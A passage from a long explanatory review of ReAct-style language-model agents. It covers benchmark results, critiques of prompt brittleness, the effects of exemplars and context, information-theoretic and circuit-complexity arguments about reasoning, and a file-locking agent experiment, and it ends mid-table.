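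Both methods got roughly seven in ten questions wrong, so the shares of failures from each cause are comparable. Hallucinations made up 56% of chain-of-thought failures and none of ReAct's. But with ReAct, the share from reasoning errors rose by 31 percentage points and the share from failed searches by 23, a combined increase of 54 points that nearly offset the drop in hallucinations.

Many of the reasoning errors were loops, in which the model kept repeating the same thought and action. The researchers suspect that greedy decoding caused them. In other cases the plan was poor. One question listed nine cast members of *Hairspray* and asked for the middle name of an actress who had appeared with them. The agent began looking up the nine one at a time, although it was limited to seven steps. The searches failed partly because the search tool was weak. For the FEVER claim that Soyuz was part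 of the American space program, the agent read the openings of two pages, found that neither mentioned the other's subject, and answered that there wasn't enough information. The claim is false, and a search engine that returned relevant passages might have shown this.

ReAct's correct answers rested on invented facts or reasoning less often than chain of thought's did (6% versus 14%). ReAct was still sometimes right by luck. For example, when asked whether the board game San Marco or About Time came out first, the ReAct agent answered correctly after reading about a district of Venice and recalling a 2013 film. The scoring may also have slightly understated ReAct's accuracy. One HotpotQA question was about the size of a hotel that had grown since the benchmark's creators wrote the reference answer. The act-only agent could also search, but only the ReAct agent found the current figure, which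 counted as wrong because it didn't match the reference.

### Combining search with a vote

Chain of thought failed mostly by inventing facts, while ReAct failed mostly by getting stuck in loops or running bad searches. This suggested that each method could succeed where the other failed, so the researchers wrote two rules for switching between ReAct and a self-consistency vote over chain-of-thought answers.

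- **ReAct, then CoT-SC.** The agent searches first. If it has no answer after seven steps on HotpotQA or five on FEVER, the program takes a vote among chains of thought.
- **CoT-SC, then ReAct.** The program samples n chains of thought first. If the most common answer gets fewer than n/2 votes, the ReAct agent takes over. With 21 chains, ten votes or fewer for the leading answer would trigger a search.

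Searching first scored 35.1% on HotpotQA, compared with 34.2% for voting first. On FEVER, voting first did better, with 64.6% compared with 62.0%. All four scores were higher than those of ReAct or voting alone. With three to five samples, the combinations did as well as a vote over 21 samples.

Switching between ReAct and the vote helped because they didn't fail on all the same questions. The model had evidently memorized many of the facts these benchmarks test, and recalling one takes a single step, while finding it on Wikipedia takes several, any of which can go wrong. When the model doesn't know a fact, it tends to invent different ones across its reasoning chains, so the vote splits and searching is worth the extra steps.

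Neither rule checks whether an answer is true. If the sampled answers agree on a false or outdated fact, the program never starts a search. If the agent finishes its search with a wrong answer, no vote follows, because the program takes a vote only when the agent runs out of steps. The combinations also scored far below the best systems trained for these two benchmarks at the time, which reached 67.5% on HotpotQA and 89.5% on FEVER.

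### Chores and shopping

ReAct's largest gains came in ALFWorld and WebShop, where every agent must act and the comparison is between acting with and without written thoughts. Yao and colleagues wrote three example trajectories for each of ALFWorld's six types of chore and made six prompts per type, each with a different ordered pair of examples. On 134 new games, ReAct succeeded 71% of the time with its best set of prompts, 57% on average and 48% with its worst. The act-only agent reached 45% at best. BUTLER, an earlier agent trained to imitate 100,000 expert trajectories for each type of chore, reached 37%. GPT-3 did better than PaLM with the same ReAct prompts, at 78.4%, so the method didn't depend on one model.

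In one game that Yao and colleagues print in full, the goal is to put a clean knife on a countertop. Both agents found a knife and picked it up. The ReAct agent wrote that it now had to clean the knife at the sink, then went there and cleaned it. The act-only agent walked to another countertop and tried to clean the knife there. The game returned a message that nothing had happened. The agent repeated the same few commands until the end and never used the information it needed, which was in its context.

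ReAct's advantage may be smaller than 71% to 45%. The act-only agent's best results on the six types of chore range from 41% to 88%, which hardly fits an overall score of 45%, so they probably come from different prompts for different types. The simple average of the best results is 64% for the act-only agent and 75% for ReAct, and the two agents tie at 41% on chores that involve two objects. The next section discusses another reason for caution. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) points out that the exemplars always showed the same type of chore as the game the agent then had to play.

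WebShop has 1.18 million real products with cluttered descriptions. Given one exemplar, ReAct bought a product that met every requirement in 40.0% of 500 shopping requests, compared with 30.1% for the act-only agent. Two agents trained on WebShop, one by imitation and the other by imitation and reinforcement learning, reached about 29%. Skilled human shoppers reached 59.6%.

In one example from Yao and colleagues, the request was for a sixteen-pack of apple cinnamon freeze-dried banana chips for under $50. The act-only agent clicked the first search result and bought a 100-pack of fruit crisps for $85. The ReAct agent wrote down why each of the first three results didn't quite match, opened the closest and found it came in the right flavour and pack size.

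These results are better evidence for written reasoning than the HotpotQA comparison is for search, because an act-only agent can open the same pages as a ReAct agent. But they don't fully separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of the information the agent finds. Thoughts change which pages the agent opens, so after a few steps the two agents are choosing from different information. In the shopping example, the thoughts led the agent to the product page that listed a sixteen-pack.

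### What the thoughts have to contain

Yao and colleagues used ALFWorld to test whether the content of the thoughts matters, since any text between actions might help by giving the model more computation or repeating the goal. They rewrote the thoughts in their exemplars and kept the same actions. The new thoughts followed *Inner Monologue*, an earlier system for controlling robots, and were limited to breaking down the goal and stating the current subgoal. They left out reasoning about whether a subgoal was complete, what came next, and where an object might be found based on common sense. The best score fell from 71% to 53%, and the average from 57% to 48%.

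In the knife game, this version of the agent kept writing that it needed to find a clean knife. When it found a knife, it carried the knife straight to the countertop without washing it, then repeatedly tried to put it down. Its thoughts described the goal in a way that left out the step of washing it. But on cleaning chores overall, the restricted thoughts did better than the full ones (68% compared with 58% at best), so the pattern isn't uniform.

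The ReAct paper also describes a game in which a person edited the agent's thoughts. The agent had written something false and was failing. It succeeded after the person deleted the false sentence from one thought and added hints to a later one. The paper argues that changing a few actions might not have worked, because the false belief would still have been in the context. This is a single game, and the hints gave the agent new information as well as changing its reasoning, but the example does show the agent acting on what its thoughts contained.

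### From exemplars to training

Smaller models couldn't learn the method from a prompt. When Yao and colleagues gave PaLM models of 8 and 62 billion parameters the same HotpotQA exemplars, ReAct did worse than answering directly, chain of thought and act-only. They then fine-tuned these models on 3,000 ReAct trajectories that ended in correct answers, and did the same for the other methods. After fine-tuning, ReAct came first. The fine-tuned 8-billion model using ReAct beat every prompted method on the 62-billion model, and the fine-tuned 62-billion model using ReAct beat every prompted method on the 540-billion model.

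"ReAct: Synergizing Reasoning and Acting in Language Models" argues that training on answers or chains of thought mostly teaches a model to memorise facts, some of them false, while training on trajectories teaches it how to find facts. Scores for the methods without search did start to fall soon after training began, while scores for ReAct and act-only kept improving with more training. The prompted agent may therefore have done poorly on HotpotQA because the model was bad at searching.

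Prompted loops were also fragile. The model writes its action as ordinary text, followed by the word "Observation". The program then has to stop the model, run the action and paste in the real result. *Intelligent Assistants for the Semiconductor Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Planning Agents* (2025) describes a ReAct agent for engineers who investigate faulty chips. The loop broke with Llama 3 models because they failed to stop at "Observation". Including sample trajectories in the prompt made the results worse, because models copied irrelevant details from them, such as job numbers. Clear instructions without examples worked better.

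Developers have since moved most of this out of the prompt. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) traces the development from ReAct through Toolformer, which trained a model to decide when to call outside services, to systems that offer a model thousands of them. The program now sends the model a list of tools in a fixed format, and the model replies with a structured request that the program can run without interpreting prose.

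### The loop in current agents

ReAct's basic cycle has hardly changed. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Language Model Agents* (Gupta, Singh and colleagues, 2025) calls ReAct the predominant way to build agents from language models. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works. If a user asks Codex to add a diagram to a project's README file, the model returns some reasoning and a request to run a command that prints the file. Codex runs the command, adds the reasoning, the request and the output to the end of the prompt, and calls the model again. The cycle repeats, sometimes through hundreds of tool requests, until the model writes a message to the user instead of requesting a tool. Each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the last one, so the server can reuse its earlier computation.

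Anthropic's *Thinking in tool and multi-turn workflows* calls this alternation interleaved thinking. In its example, a user wants to know how the revenue from 150 units at $50 each compares with the monthly average. Without interleaving, the model thinks once at the start, then makes all its tool calls without thinking again. With interleaving, it calculates $7,500, thinks about how to use that figure, looks up the average of $5,200, and thinks again before answering that the revenue is 44% higher. The model may skip thinking on simple requests, much as the 2022 agents wrote thoughts at only a few points in a game.

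For a time, Anthropic also offered a "think" tool, an action that gave the model a place to write during a complex task. Yao and colleagues had given thoughts almost the same form in ReAct. Anthropic now recommends the models' built-in thinking instead in most cases.

A developer can still get something close to the act-only agent of 2022 by forcing a tool call, which makes some Claude models act without thinking first. Claude Opus 5.5 and several other 2026 models reject forced tool calls when thinking is on.

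Training now uses far more than 3,000 trajectories. Alibaba's Tongyi Lab built its research agent by continuing a model's general training on large numbers of synthetic agent trajectories, then training it to imitate selected demonstrations, and finally using reinforcement learning. According to the *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025), the team chose plain ReAct because it expected elaborate hand-designed structures to become obsolete as models improved. The agent scored 70.9% on GAIA and 43.4% on BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. For long tasks, the team added a variant in which the model sees a running report and its latest result instead of the full history.

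The Chinese company MiniMax describes a similar effort for coding in *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026). It collected real changes to public software projects, built a working copy of each project, and let the model try to make the change as an agent. For bug fixes, the reward depends on whether the tests that failed before now pass and the others still pass. The M2.7 model scored 77.8% on BrowseComp. Since both agents alternate reasoning with tool calls, the difference of 34 percentage points between them must come mostly from the models, their training and their tools. High scores for current agents are therefore weak evidence that alternation helps, although they show that it doesn't prevent high scores.

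*DeepTool* (2026) provides some more direct evidence on one part of the design, whether the agent should keep its earlier thoughts. It compares two versions of an agent that reasons with tools, one that carries its thoughts from step to step and one that keeps only the tools' outputs. Keeping the thoughts improved results on all seven benchmarks. Without them, the model had to work out its constraints and partial conclusions again from the raw outputs. The improvement agrees with Peleg Pelc and colleagues' result for reasoning tasks but not with their result for coding.

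Trained models also choose whether to use a tool at all, a choice that Yao and colleagues made with switching rules outside the model. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) treats each step as a choice between writing more reasoning and running code, so reasoning without tools is the case where the model never runs code. On hard maths problems, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B ran code for 99.7% and MiniMax-M2.7 for 66.4%, yet both solved 99.2% of the 2025 AIME. M2.7 therefore relied on its own reasoning for about a third of the problems, with little or no loss of accuracy.

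Some researchers are now moving part of an agent's reasoning out of text. In *TAC-CoT* (2026), an agent does much of its reasoning in internal states, while its tool calls and their results stay readable. After each stretch of hidden reasoning, it compares the model's scores for calling a tool and for answering, and does whichever scores higher. A person could still check what such an agent had looked up, but could no longer correct it by editing a written thought, as the ReAct researchers did in ALFWorld.

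## The case that the contents of the prompt matter more

The ReAct prompts of 2022 contained complete worked solutions to similar tasks. If an agent with such a prompt beats one with a plainer prompt, the worked solutions may explain the difference, rather than the reasoning method. Any facts included in the prompt along with a method could also explain it.

Yao and colleagues partly controlled for prompt contents by using the same sample tasks for every method, but some later comparisons don't. *Turbo Harness* (2026), which tests ways to improve the program around a model, gives its ReAct agent both demonstrations and an instruction to write thoughts, and gives its default agent neither, so we can't tell from a gap in their scores which addition mattered. ReAct prompts also differ from one another. The one in *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience* (2026) has no worked examples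 of ALFWorld but lists the available actions at every turn, while Yao and colleagues' 2022 prompt had examples and no list.

### Moving, emptying and removing the thoughts

The central study is *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, by Mudit Verma, Siddhant Bhambri and Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University. An expanded version appeared as *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?* (Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati, 2025). The researchers rewrote only the exemplars in Yao and colleagues' ALFWorld prompts, which have two each. The games stayed the same, and the agent still saw the result of each action before choosing the next.

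The exemplars were changed in three ways. One change gathered all the thoughts into a single thought at the start. An agent can't know at the start what it will find, so "Now I find a spraybottle" became "Once I find a spraybottle". A more general version replaced the names with "the object" and "the desired location".

Another variation weakened the content of the thoughts. Placebo thoughts contained only an instruction to take a deep breath and work step by step. Other versions replaced the guidance with failed actions, sometimes followed by a thought explaining the failure.

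Finally, they made the exemplars less like the task, by using synonyms for objects and places or by showing a different type of chore. The table gives the percentage of games each model won.

| Exemplars | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Instruct | GPT-4 (March 2023) | GPT-4 (June 2023) | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ReAct | 27.6 | 50.7 | 23.3 | 26.7 | 56.6 |
| No thoughts (act-only) | 34.3 | 44.0 | – | 70.0 | 43.3 |
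| All thoughts first | 46.6 | 61.9 | 43.3 | 40.0 | 50.0 |
| Thoughts first, without names | 41.0 | 50.7 | 33.3 | 26.6 | 46.6 |
| Placebo thoughts | 30.0 | 41.0 | 36.6 | 36.6 | 30.0 |
| Failed actions | 43.3 | 47.0 | 50.0 | 60.0 | 53.3 |
| Failed actions, explained | 41.6 | 44.7 | 36.6 | 36.6 | 30.0 |
| Synonyms | 1.6 | 47.6 | 13.3 | 10.0 | 50.0 |
| One exemplar of another chore | 28.3 | 17.9 | 16.6 | 20.0 | 60.0 |
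| Both exemplars of another chore | 1.6 | 5.2 | 0 | 3.3 | 6.6 |

Moving the thoughts to the start helped all four OpenAI models. The March version of GPT-4 went from winning 23.3% of its games to 43.3%, and even placebo thoughts raised its win rate to 36.6%. The June version did best with no thoughts, winning 70% of its games compared with 26.7% for standard ReAct. These results are evidence against the idea that an agent needs a fresh thought between its actions.

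But an agent that writes all its thoughts first still reasons in writing and still gets a new observation after every action. The change therefore tests only the timing of the thoughts, not whether reasoning helps or whether acting and observing do.

The researchers' own figures also contradict their conclusion that the content of the thoughts has little influence. Claude 3 Opus fell from 56.6% to 30% with placebo thoughts, a loss of 16 wins in 60 games, while GPT-4 gained 8 wins from the same change. With no thoughts, Claude won 43.3% of games, worse than with real thoughts but better than with placebo ones. For the June version of GPT-4, adding ordinary thoughts to an act-only prompt lowered the win rate by 43 percentage points.

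GPT-4 and Claude each played only 60 games, ten of each type of chore, so a score near 50% has a 95% margin of error of about 13 points either way. The published intervals are narrower, at about 10 points either way, which is the width that 100 games would give. Chance could explain GPT-4's gain from placebo thoughts, but Claude's loss is harder to explain by chance.

### A question of format

GPT-4's 23.3% is strangely low, given that the much older GPT-3 won 78.4% of games in Yao and colleagues' experiments. One possible reason is that ALFWorld accepts only exact commands, and models often got them wrong right after a thought. GPT-3.5 Instruct's next action after a thought was invalid 40% of the time, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's was invalid 80% of the time. When all the thoughts come at the start, fewer actions directly follow a thought, so some of the improvement could come from fewer invalid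 commands rather than better planning.

The expanded study also tried GPT-4o, which scored zero with every ALFWorld prompt. It kept writing justifications before its commands, and the researchers chose not to write a more forgiving parser for one model. Yet in *Self-Generated In-Context Examples Improve LLM Agents for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Sarukkai, Xie and Fatahalian (2025) got 88% from GPT-4o on ALFWorld with a ReAct-style agent that makes separate calls for the plan, the thought and the action.

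Newer models have had similar trouble. In *Embodied Task Planning via Graph-Informed Action Generation with Large Language Models* (2026), ReAct won 61% of ALFWorld games with Qwen3-235B. The paper gives no ReAct score for Gemini 2.5 Flash or DeepSeek-R1 because both kept sending commands that the game didn't recognise. A model may therefore score zero on ALFWorld more because of how it punctuates its commands than because of what it decides to do.

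The expanded study's results on WebShop are weaker still. No model bought the right product more than 8% of the time with any prompt, compared with 40% for PaLM in 2022. Bhambri and colleagues suggest this is because their randomly chosen requests were less like the exemplar than the original requests were. That seems unlikely to explain so large a drop, because Yao and colleagues used one exemplar for 500 varied requests, few of which can have resembled it closely. With GPT-4, the comparison between ReAct and act-only is based on just two correct purchases against four.

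### Exemplars that don't match the task

The strongest result in the study is that no model won more than 6.6% of its games when both exemplars showed a different type of chore (last row of the table), even though the types share up to 80% of their actions.

The absence of needed commands from the exemplars, such as the one for heating food, could explain only part of the problem. GPT-3.5 Instruct dropped from 52% to 9% when the exemplars showed how to put one object somewhere and the task was to put two objects there, which needs no new commands. The model seems to have followed the exemplar's plan instead of adapting it. Bhambri and colleagues see this as imitation and retrieval, with little reasoning involved.

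Synonyms gave a more mixed result. The researchers changed 36 names in the exemplars, so that a cabinet became a cupboard and a microwave an oven, but kept the original names in the game. GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 27.6% to 1.6%, and both versions of GPT-4 lost at least ten points. GPT-3.5 Instruct lost three points. Claude lost under seven points, or four games, which is too few to justify the researchers' description of the loss as severe. The synonyms also made the exemplars misleading. They showed the game accepting "cupboard", which the real game would reject, so a model that followed them would send commands that failed.

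An agent doesn't need every exemplar to match its task. When the prompt contained six exemplars, one for each type of chore, GPT-3.5 Turbo won 32% of games, the March GPT-4 23.3% and Claude 50%, all fairly close to their standard scores. The matching exemplar always came last, the position that worked best for GPT-3.5 Turbo. A designer who knows what kinds of job an agent will face can include one example of each, but this doesn't help with kinds of job that nobody foresaw.

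Mismatched exemplars also hurt the thoughts-first prompt, cutting GPT-3.5 Turbo's score from 46.6% to 10.4%, so the sensitivity isn't limited to prompts that alternate thoughts with actions. The drop doesn't show that thoughts are useless, since a model might need a suitable example before it can write useful ones. Testing that would require varying the thoughts and the match together, but the researchers mostly changed one thing at a time.

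All of this concerns models from 2023 and early 2024 that did not reason by default. The next section covers experiments that remove or swap the thoughts of current models.

### Better examples for the same agent

Other experiments keep the ReAct loop and change only the examples. Sarukkai and colleagues started with 18 human-written ALFWorld trajectories and had the agent retrieve the six most relevant at each decision. With GPT-4o-mini, the agent won 73% of games. Adding its successful trajectories from attempts at 3,500 training tasks raised the score to 89%, and keeping the collections and trajectories that worked best as examples raised it to 93%. Using the stronger GPT-4o with the original 18 examples gave 88%, so better examples helped at least as much as a better model.

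Performance on two other tasks improved less, from 75% to 82% on writing database queries and from 55% to 72% on a game of combining elements. Some trajectories succeeded despite bad steps, and the agent did worse when it imitated them.

Gupta and colleagues ran a similar test on AppWorld, where an agent writes code to operate simulated apps such as email, payments and shopping. They used a GPT-4o ReAct agent on 168 tasks.

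| Demonstrations in the prompt | Tasks solved | Tasks solved on repeated runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.1% | 22.0% |
| One fixed, handwritten | 50.6% | 40.5% |
| One chosen at random from the agent's own successes | 58.9% | 43.5% |
| The most similar of those | 64.0% | 57.1% |
| Two chosen to cover the task together | 65.8% | 61.3% |

Adding a random demonstration produced 23.8 of the 30.7 points gained. Choosing the most similar demonstration instead added only 5.1 more, which is not much on 168 tasks, although it made success considerably more repeatable. In ALFWorld, by contrast, a demonstration of the wrong chore was close to useless. AppWorld has built-in documentation that the agent can look up, so it doesn't have to learn every command from its examples. GPT-4o may also be better at adapting an example than the older models were.

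The demonstrations also helped with apps that none of them showed. On a harder set of tasks involving such apps, the agent solved 38.7% with the chosen pair and 33.6% with the fixed example. But each extra trajectory adds around 100,000 tokens per task.

Written procedures can help in a similar way. A "skill" is a file of instructions for a kind of task, which an agent reads before it starts. In *SkillsBench* (2026), carefully prepared skills raised success by an average of 16.6 percentage points across 18 combinations of model and agent software, with gains from 4.1 to 25.7 points. Short procedures worked better than exhaustive documentation. But the extra text helps only if its content is useful. According to *Skill∞* (2026), an agent solved 45.5% of the same benchmark without skills, 56.4% with skills prepared by people, and 42.9% with skills the model wrote for itself. Sarukkai and colleagues'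 agent did learn from its own output, perhaps because the environment had first confirmed which attempts succeeded.

So the contents of a prompt can make a difference of 15 to 30 points with the method held constant, but the method still matters. The trajectories in both agent experiments include thoughts, which showed the agent how to reason as well as how to act. Both teams also used the agent's latest thought to search for relevant examples, so the reasoning helped decide what went into the prompt. And when Gupta and colleagues had an agent plan the whole task before starting it, the agent did worse than ReAct, even with more demonstrations. They think it committed to inaccurate plans before seeing anything, which alternating reasoning and action should avoid.

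### Examples and facts about the case

Saying that "the contents matter" runs together two things. Split the context c into e, the examples and general instructions, and x, what the model has been told about the present case. The model then chooses from

π(a | e, x)

Suppose the Lisbon traveller's agent has an example of somebody booking a hotel in Porto. The example, which belongs to e, may show the agent that it should add breakfast to the price and open the booking page before deciding. This could improve its choice between the Alba and the Brisa. But the agent can't learn from any number of Porto bookings that the Brisa is full on the second night, because that fact belongs to x.

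Examples from the same environment also show what is usually true there, such as where soap tends to be. Chen and Chen (2026), in *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents*, wrote a simple script that searches places in the order in which objects of that type most often appeared in ALFWorld's training games. The script uses no language model, and it won all 134 unseen games. It still had to check at each stop whether the object was there, because past games could only suggest where to look first.

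An object's location can enter a prompt unnoticed through the list of available actions, which offers "take bowl 1 from cabinet 4" only if the bowl is in that cabinet. A version of the script that read this list and ignored the game's descriptions also won every game. An agent whose prompt includes the list gets the location twice, while the agents of 2022 had to find it in the description. It would be a mistake to compare their scores as if only the reasoning differed.

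Chen and Chen also tested the same agents with and without a hint about where the object was. For Qwen2.5-7B without special training, a true hint raised success from 18.7% to 36.6% and a false one cut it to 3.0%. A version trained on ALFWorld succeeded 91.8% of the time without a hint, 99.3% with a true one and 64.9% with a false one. Given a false hint, the trained agent went to the named place first in every game. This is clear evidence that case-specific information matters. It also lends some support to ReAct, since an agent can get such information through its own actions.

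However, information in the context doesn't always affect what the agent does. When Chen and Chen replaced the report of a successful action with "Nothing happens", the trained agent almost always still took the same next action, because it had learned a routine that rarely required it to check whether an action had worked.

Examples in the prompt may help by getting a model to use facts it already has. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) placed the name of a fruit on each point of a grid and gave models a list of the fruits passed on a random walk. The models then had to name the fruit two steps to the right of a given one. They did poorly at first. Adding solved examples from other grids, with the fruits in different places, improved the predictions of nine models, although the examples contained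 no facts about the grid in question.

The researchers could read the layout of the current grid from the models' internal states equally well with and without the examples. Erasing that layout hurt performance more when the examples were present, so the models were relying on it more. Matsutani and colleagues caution that better use of the layout explains only part of the gain, since the models also learned shortcuts such as ruling out unlikely answers. Demonstrations from other websites also helped models choose the next action on an unfamiliar website.

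## What reasoning can add without a new observation

A model produces written reasoning from its weights and its context, so the reasoning can't bring in a fact from outside. It can still help the model use the information it already has. Models often choose better actions after writing out their reasoning, because a model that answers at once may leave much of its context unused. Similarly, the solved grids that Matsutani and colleagues put in their prompts helped models use what they already had, although the examples contained no facts about the grid in question.

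### The limit for an ideal decision-maker

Let X be the fact that the right action depends on, C the context, and R the reasoning that a model generates from C. The mutual information I(X; C) measures, in bits, how much C reduces the uncertainty about X. With the weights fixed, R depends only on C and on the random draws of sampling, which have nothing to do with X. Anyone who already has C therefore learns nothing more about X from R:

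I(X; C, R) = I(X; C) + I(X; R | C) = I(X; C) + 0 = I(X; C)

This is a case of the data processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, by which computing on data cannot increase its mutual information with anything else. An ideal decision-maker, who draws every valid conclusion from C at once and without effort, would choose equally well with or without R. A hundred samples of R would make no difference either, since they all come from the same C. An observation O comes from outside and can add something:

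I(X; C, O) = I(X; C) + I(X; O | C)

The last term is zero if O only repeats what C implies, and positive if O contains anything new about X.

Suppose a fair coin lies under a cup, and an agent must guess which side is up. The context contains no evidence, so I(X; C) = 0 and any guess is right half the time. Longer reasoning won't change that, and neither will a majority vote, which only selects the answer the model tends to produce. A sensor that reads the coin correctly 90% of the time supplies about 0.53 bits of information, and an agent that follows it is right 90% of the time. Taking the majority of three independent readings would raise this to 97.2%, while running three chains of thought on a single reading would leave it at 90%.

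Suppose a door starts out locked, and the context lists five occasions on which somebody turned the key. Each turn reverses the lock, so the door is now unlocked. Looking at the door would add no information, but the model still has to work out the answer from the history. It can write "unlocked, locked, unlocked, locked, unlocked", where each entry depends only on the one before it. If it has to answer immediately, it must combine all five events in a single pass and may get the answer wrong.

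### Information that a model can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give this difference a mathematical form. Let V be the set of predictors that a particular decision-maker is able to use. The uncertainty that remains after reading C is the lowest average error (measured as a negative log-probability) that any predictor f in V can reach, and the usable information is the reduction from the uncertainty without C:

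H_V(X | C) = inf_{f ∈ V} E[−log f(X | C)]

I_V(C → X) = H_V(X) − H_V(X | C)

This quantity is ordinary mutual information if V contains every possible predictor, but computation can increase it if V is smaller. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message that in principle reveals an opponent's plans but is almost useless to a reader until somebody decrypts it. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) applies the same idea to training data, with a measure of what an observer with limited computing power can learn from them.

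In the door example, suppose that both final states are equally likely in advance, and that the model is right 70% of the time in a single pass and 98% of the time after writing out the steps. The context contains one bit of information about the lock in both cases, but the usable part rises from about 0.12 bits to 0.86 bits when the model writes out the steps.

The equation for the ideal decision-maker also takes the model's weights as given, and the weights hold many facts. When a model writes down a film's release date, it gives new information to a reader who knows only the question. The date adds no information to what the weights and context already contain, but the model may need to write it down before it can compare it with another date.

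A thought can also determine which observation the agent gets next. Suppose the agent with the coin can use only one of two sensors, which are right 90% and 60% of the time, and the context gives both figures. A thought that leads the agent to choose the better sensor instead of the worse one raises its accuracy by 30 percentage points, even though the thought itself contains no information about the coin. This is what Yao and colleagues meant by reasoning to act, and it is consistent with the equation.

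### What intermediate steps let a transformer compute

Nearly all current language models are transformers, neural networks that pass their input through a fixed number of layers. Each layer processes all the tokens in parallel, so the number of layers limits how many sequential operations a single pass can perform, however long the input is. Each token the model writes goes back in at the first layer, which allows another round of computation that can build on the last.

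Theorists compare transformers with circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth and reasonable size can solve with AND, OR, NOT and majority gates. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) reports that essentially all known results place transformers that answer immediately inside TC⁰.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, analysed how much intermediate steps add to what a slightly idealised transformer can compute on an input of length n. If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of n, they add little. If it grows in proportion to n, the transformer can simulate any finite-state machine, a device that reads symbols one by one and updates its state each time. Without intermediate steps, it can't simulate all such machines, if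 standard conjectures hold. If the number of steps is polynomial in n, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that a transformer with T steps can reproduce any circuit with T gates. At each step, the transformer looks up one gate's inputs among the earlier tokens, computes the gate's output and writes it for later gates to use.

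The toggled lock only requires determining whether a count is odd or even. This problem is in TC⁰, and Li and colleagues found that a single layer was enough to learn it, though a transformer that calculates with a fixed number of digits will still fail once the history is long enough. A harder problem is to rearrange five objects many times and determine whether they have all returned to their original places. Under a standard conjecture, no transformer of fixed depth can do this in one pass for inputs of every length.

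Li and colleagues trained small transformers on a version of the five-object problem. Models that answered immediately were right about 20% of the time in most cases, the same as guessing, while models that wrote out the intermediate arrangements solved it. The models that answered immediately had also been trained to predict those arrangements, so the advantage came from writing the steps, not from richer training data.

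These theorems also help explain why Wei and colleagues' rows of dots didn't help. A dot can't record a partial result for the next step to use. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) found that filler tokens could match a chain of thought on certain tasks, but even a polynomial number of them leaves a transformer inside TC⁰. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) reports that the tokens in a real chain of thought stored intermediate values, much as variables do in a program. That evidence comes from one small model and two artificial tasks.

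The proofs concern what a model could compute with some setting of its weights as inputs grow without limit. They don't establish that training will find those weights, or that an agent's history of a dozen events is long enough for these results to matter. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, relating such results to real trained models is a central challenge for the field.

### A test with changing locks

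An experiment from October 2026 resembles the door example. In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) built a small file system with three log files and a report. The agent had to move every unlocked log file to an archive, never touch a locked file, and leave the report locked at the end. At the start, it saw which files were locked. After its second, fourth and sixth commands, a background job reversed the lock on a random file and named the file, but didn't say whether it was now locked.

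The prompt always contained the full history of events and commands, and a simple program could determine every lock from it without error. In the notation above, C determined X, so only the model's ability to use C was in question. The agent could also use one of its eight turns to check a file.

Mouseli and Moayedi used two open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason or answer directly with the same weights. They also varied which of the agent's own words stayed in the prompt, to separate the effect of generating reasoning from the effect of keeping it. The violation rate is the share of attempts to move or delete a file in the logs folder that targeted a locked file.

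| Condition | Violation rate, Qwen3-8B | Violation rate, Qwen3.5-9B | Task success, Qwen3-8B | Task success, Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 22.8% | 15.2% | 44% | 35% |
| Reasons every turn, keeps only its commands | 1.9% | 4.8% | 76% | 53% |
| Reasons every turn, also keeps its short replies | 2.3% | 3.7% | 74% | 53% |
| Reasons every turn, keeps everything | 1.4% | 3.4% | 76% | 65% |

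For Qwen3-8B, generating reasoning lowered the violation rate by 20.9 percentage points, and keeping the earlier reasoning lowered it by another 0.5 points, which could be chance. The agents that reasoned also archived more files, so they didn't avoid violations by doing nothing. Reasoning lowered the rate in every Qwen3 model tested, from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters.

Qwen3-8B made over ten times as many errors per attempt when it answered directly as when it reasoned, even though it checked files more often. It made about three checks per episode when answering directly and about one and a half when reasoning.

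Keeping past reasoning mattered more in some conditions. In sixteen-turn episodes with seven toggles, Qwen3-8B's violation rate was 4.6% when it kept only its commands and 1.7% when it kept everything. Task length may partly explain the conflicting results in earlier sections on whether an agent should keep its past reasoning. Past reasoning also helped an agent that wrote none when deciding. It cut Qwen3.5-9B's violations from 9.75 to 1.25 per 100 decisions, though partly by making the agent overly cautious. That agent safely moved a log file in 24 of 400 decisions, compared with 67 for one that wrote new reasoning for each decision but kept only its past commands.

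### Notes that go out of date

A conclusion the agent has written down can become false when its environment changes. Mouseli and Moayedi found points in past episodes where the agent had correctly noted whether a file was locked, such as that beta.log was unlocked. They then continued each episode with and without an announcement that the background job had just reversed that file's lock. The table covers the 75 cases for each model in which the reversal locked the file, and counts those in which the agent's next command moved it. Moving the file was safe without the reversal and a violation after it.

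| Condition | Qwen3-8B, no toggle | Qwen3-8B, after toggle | Qwen3.5-9B, no toggle | Qwen3.5-9B, after toggle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning, notes removed | 10 | 10 | 32 | 20 |
| No reasoning, notes kept | 36 | 31 | 33 | 17 |
| Reasoning, notes removed | 36 | 19 | 46 | 13 |
| Reasoning, notes kept | 52 | 21 | 40 | 1 |

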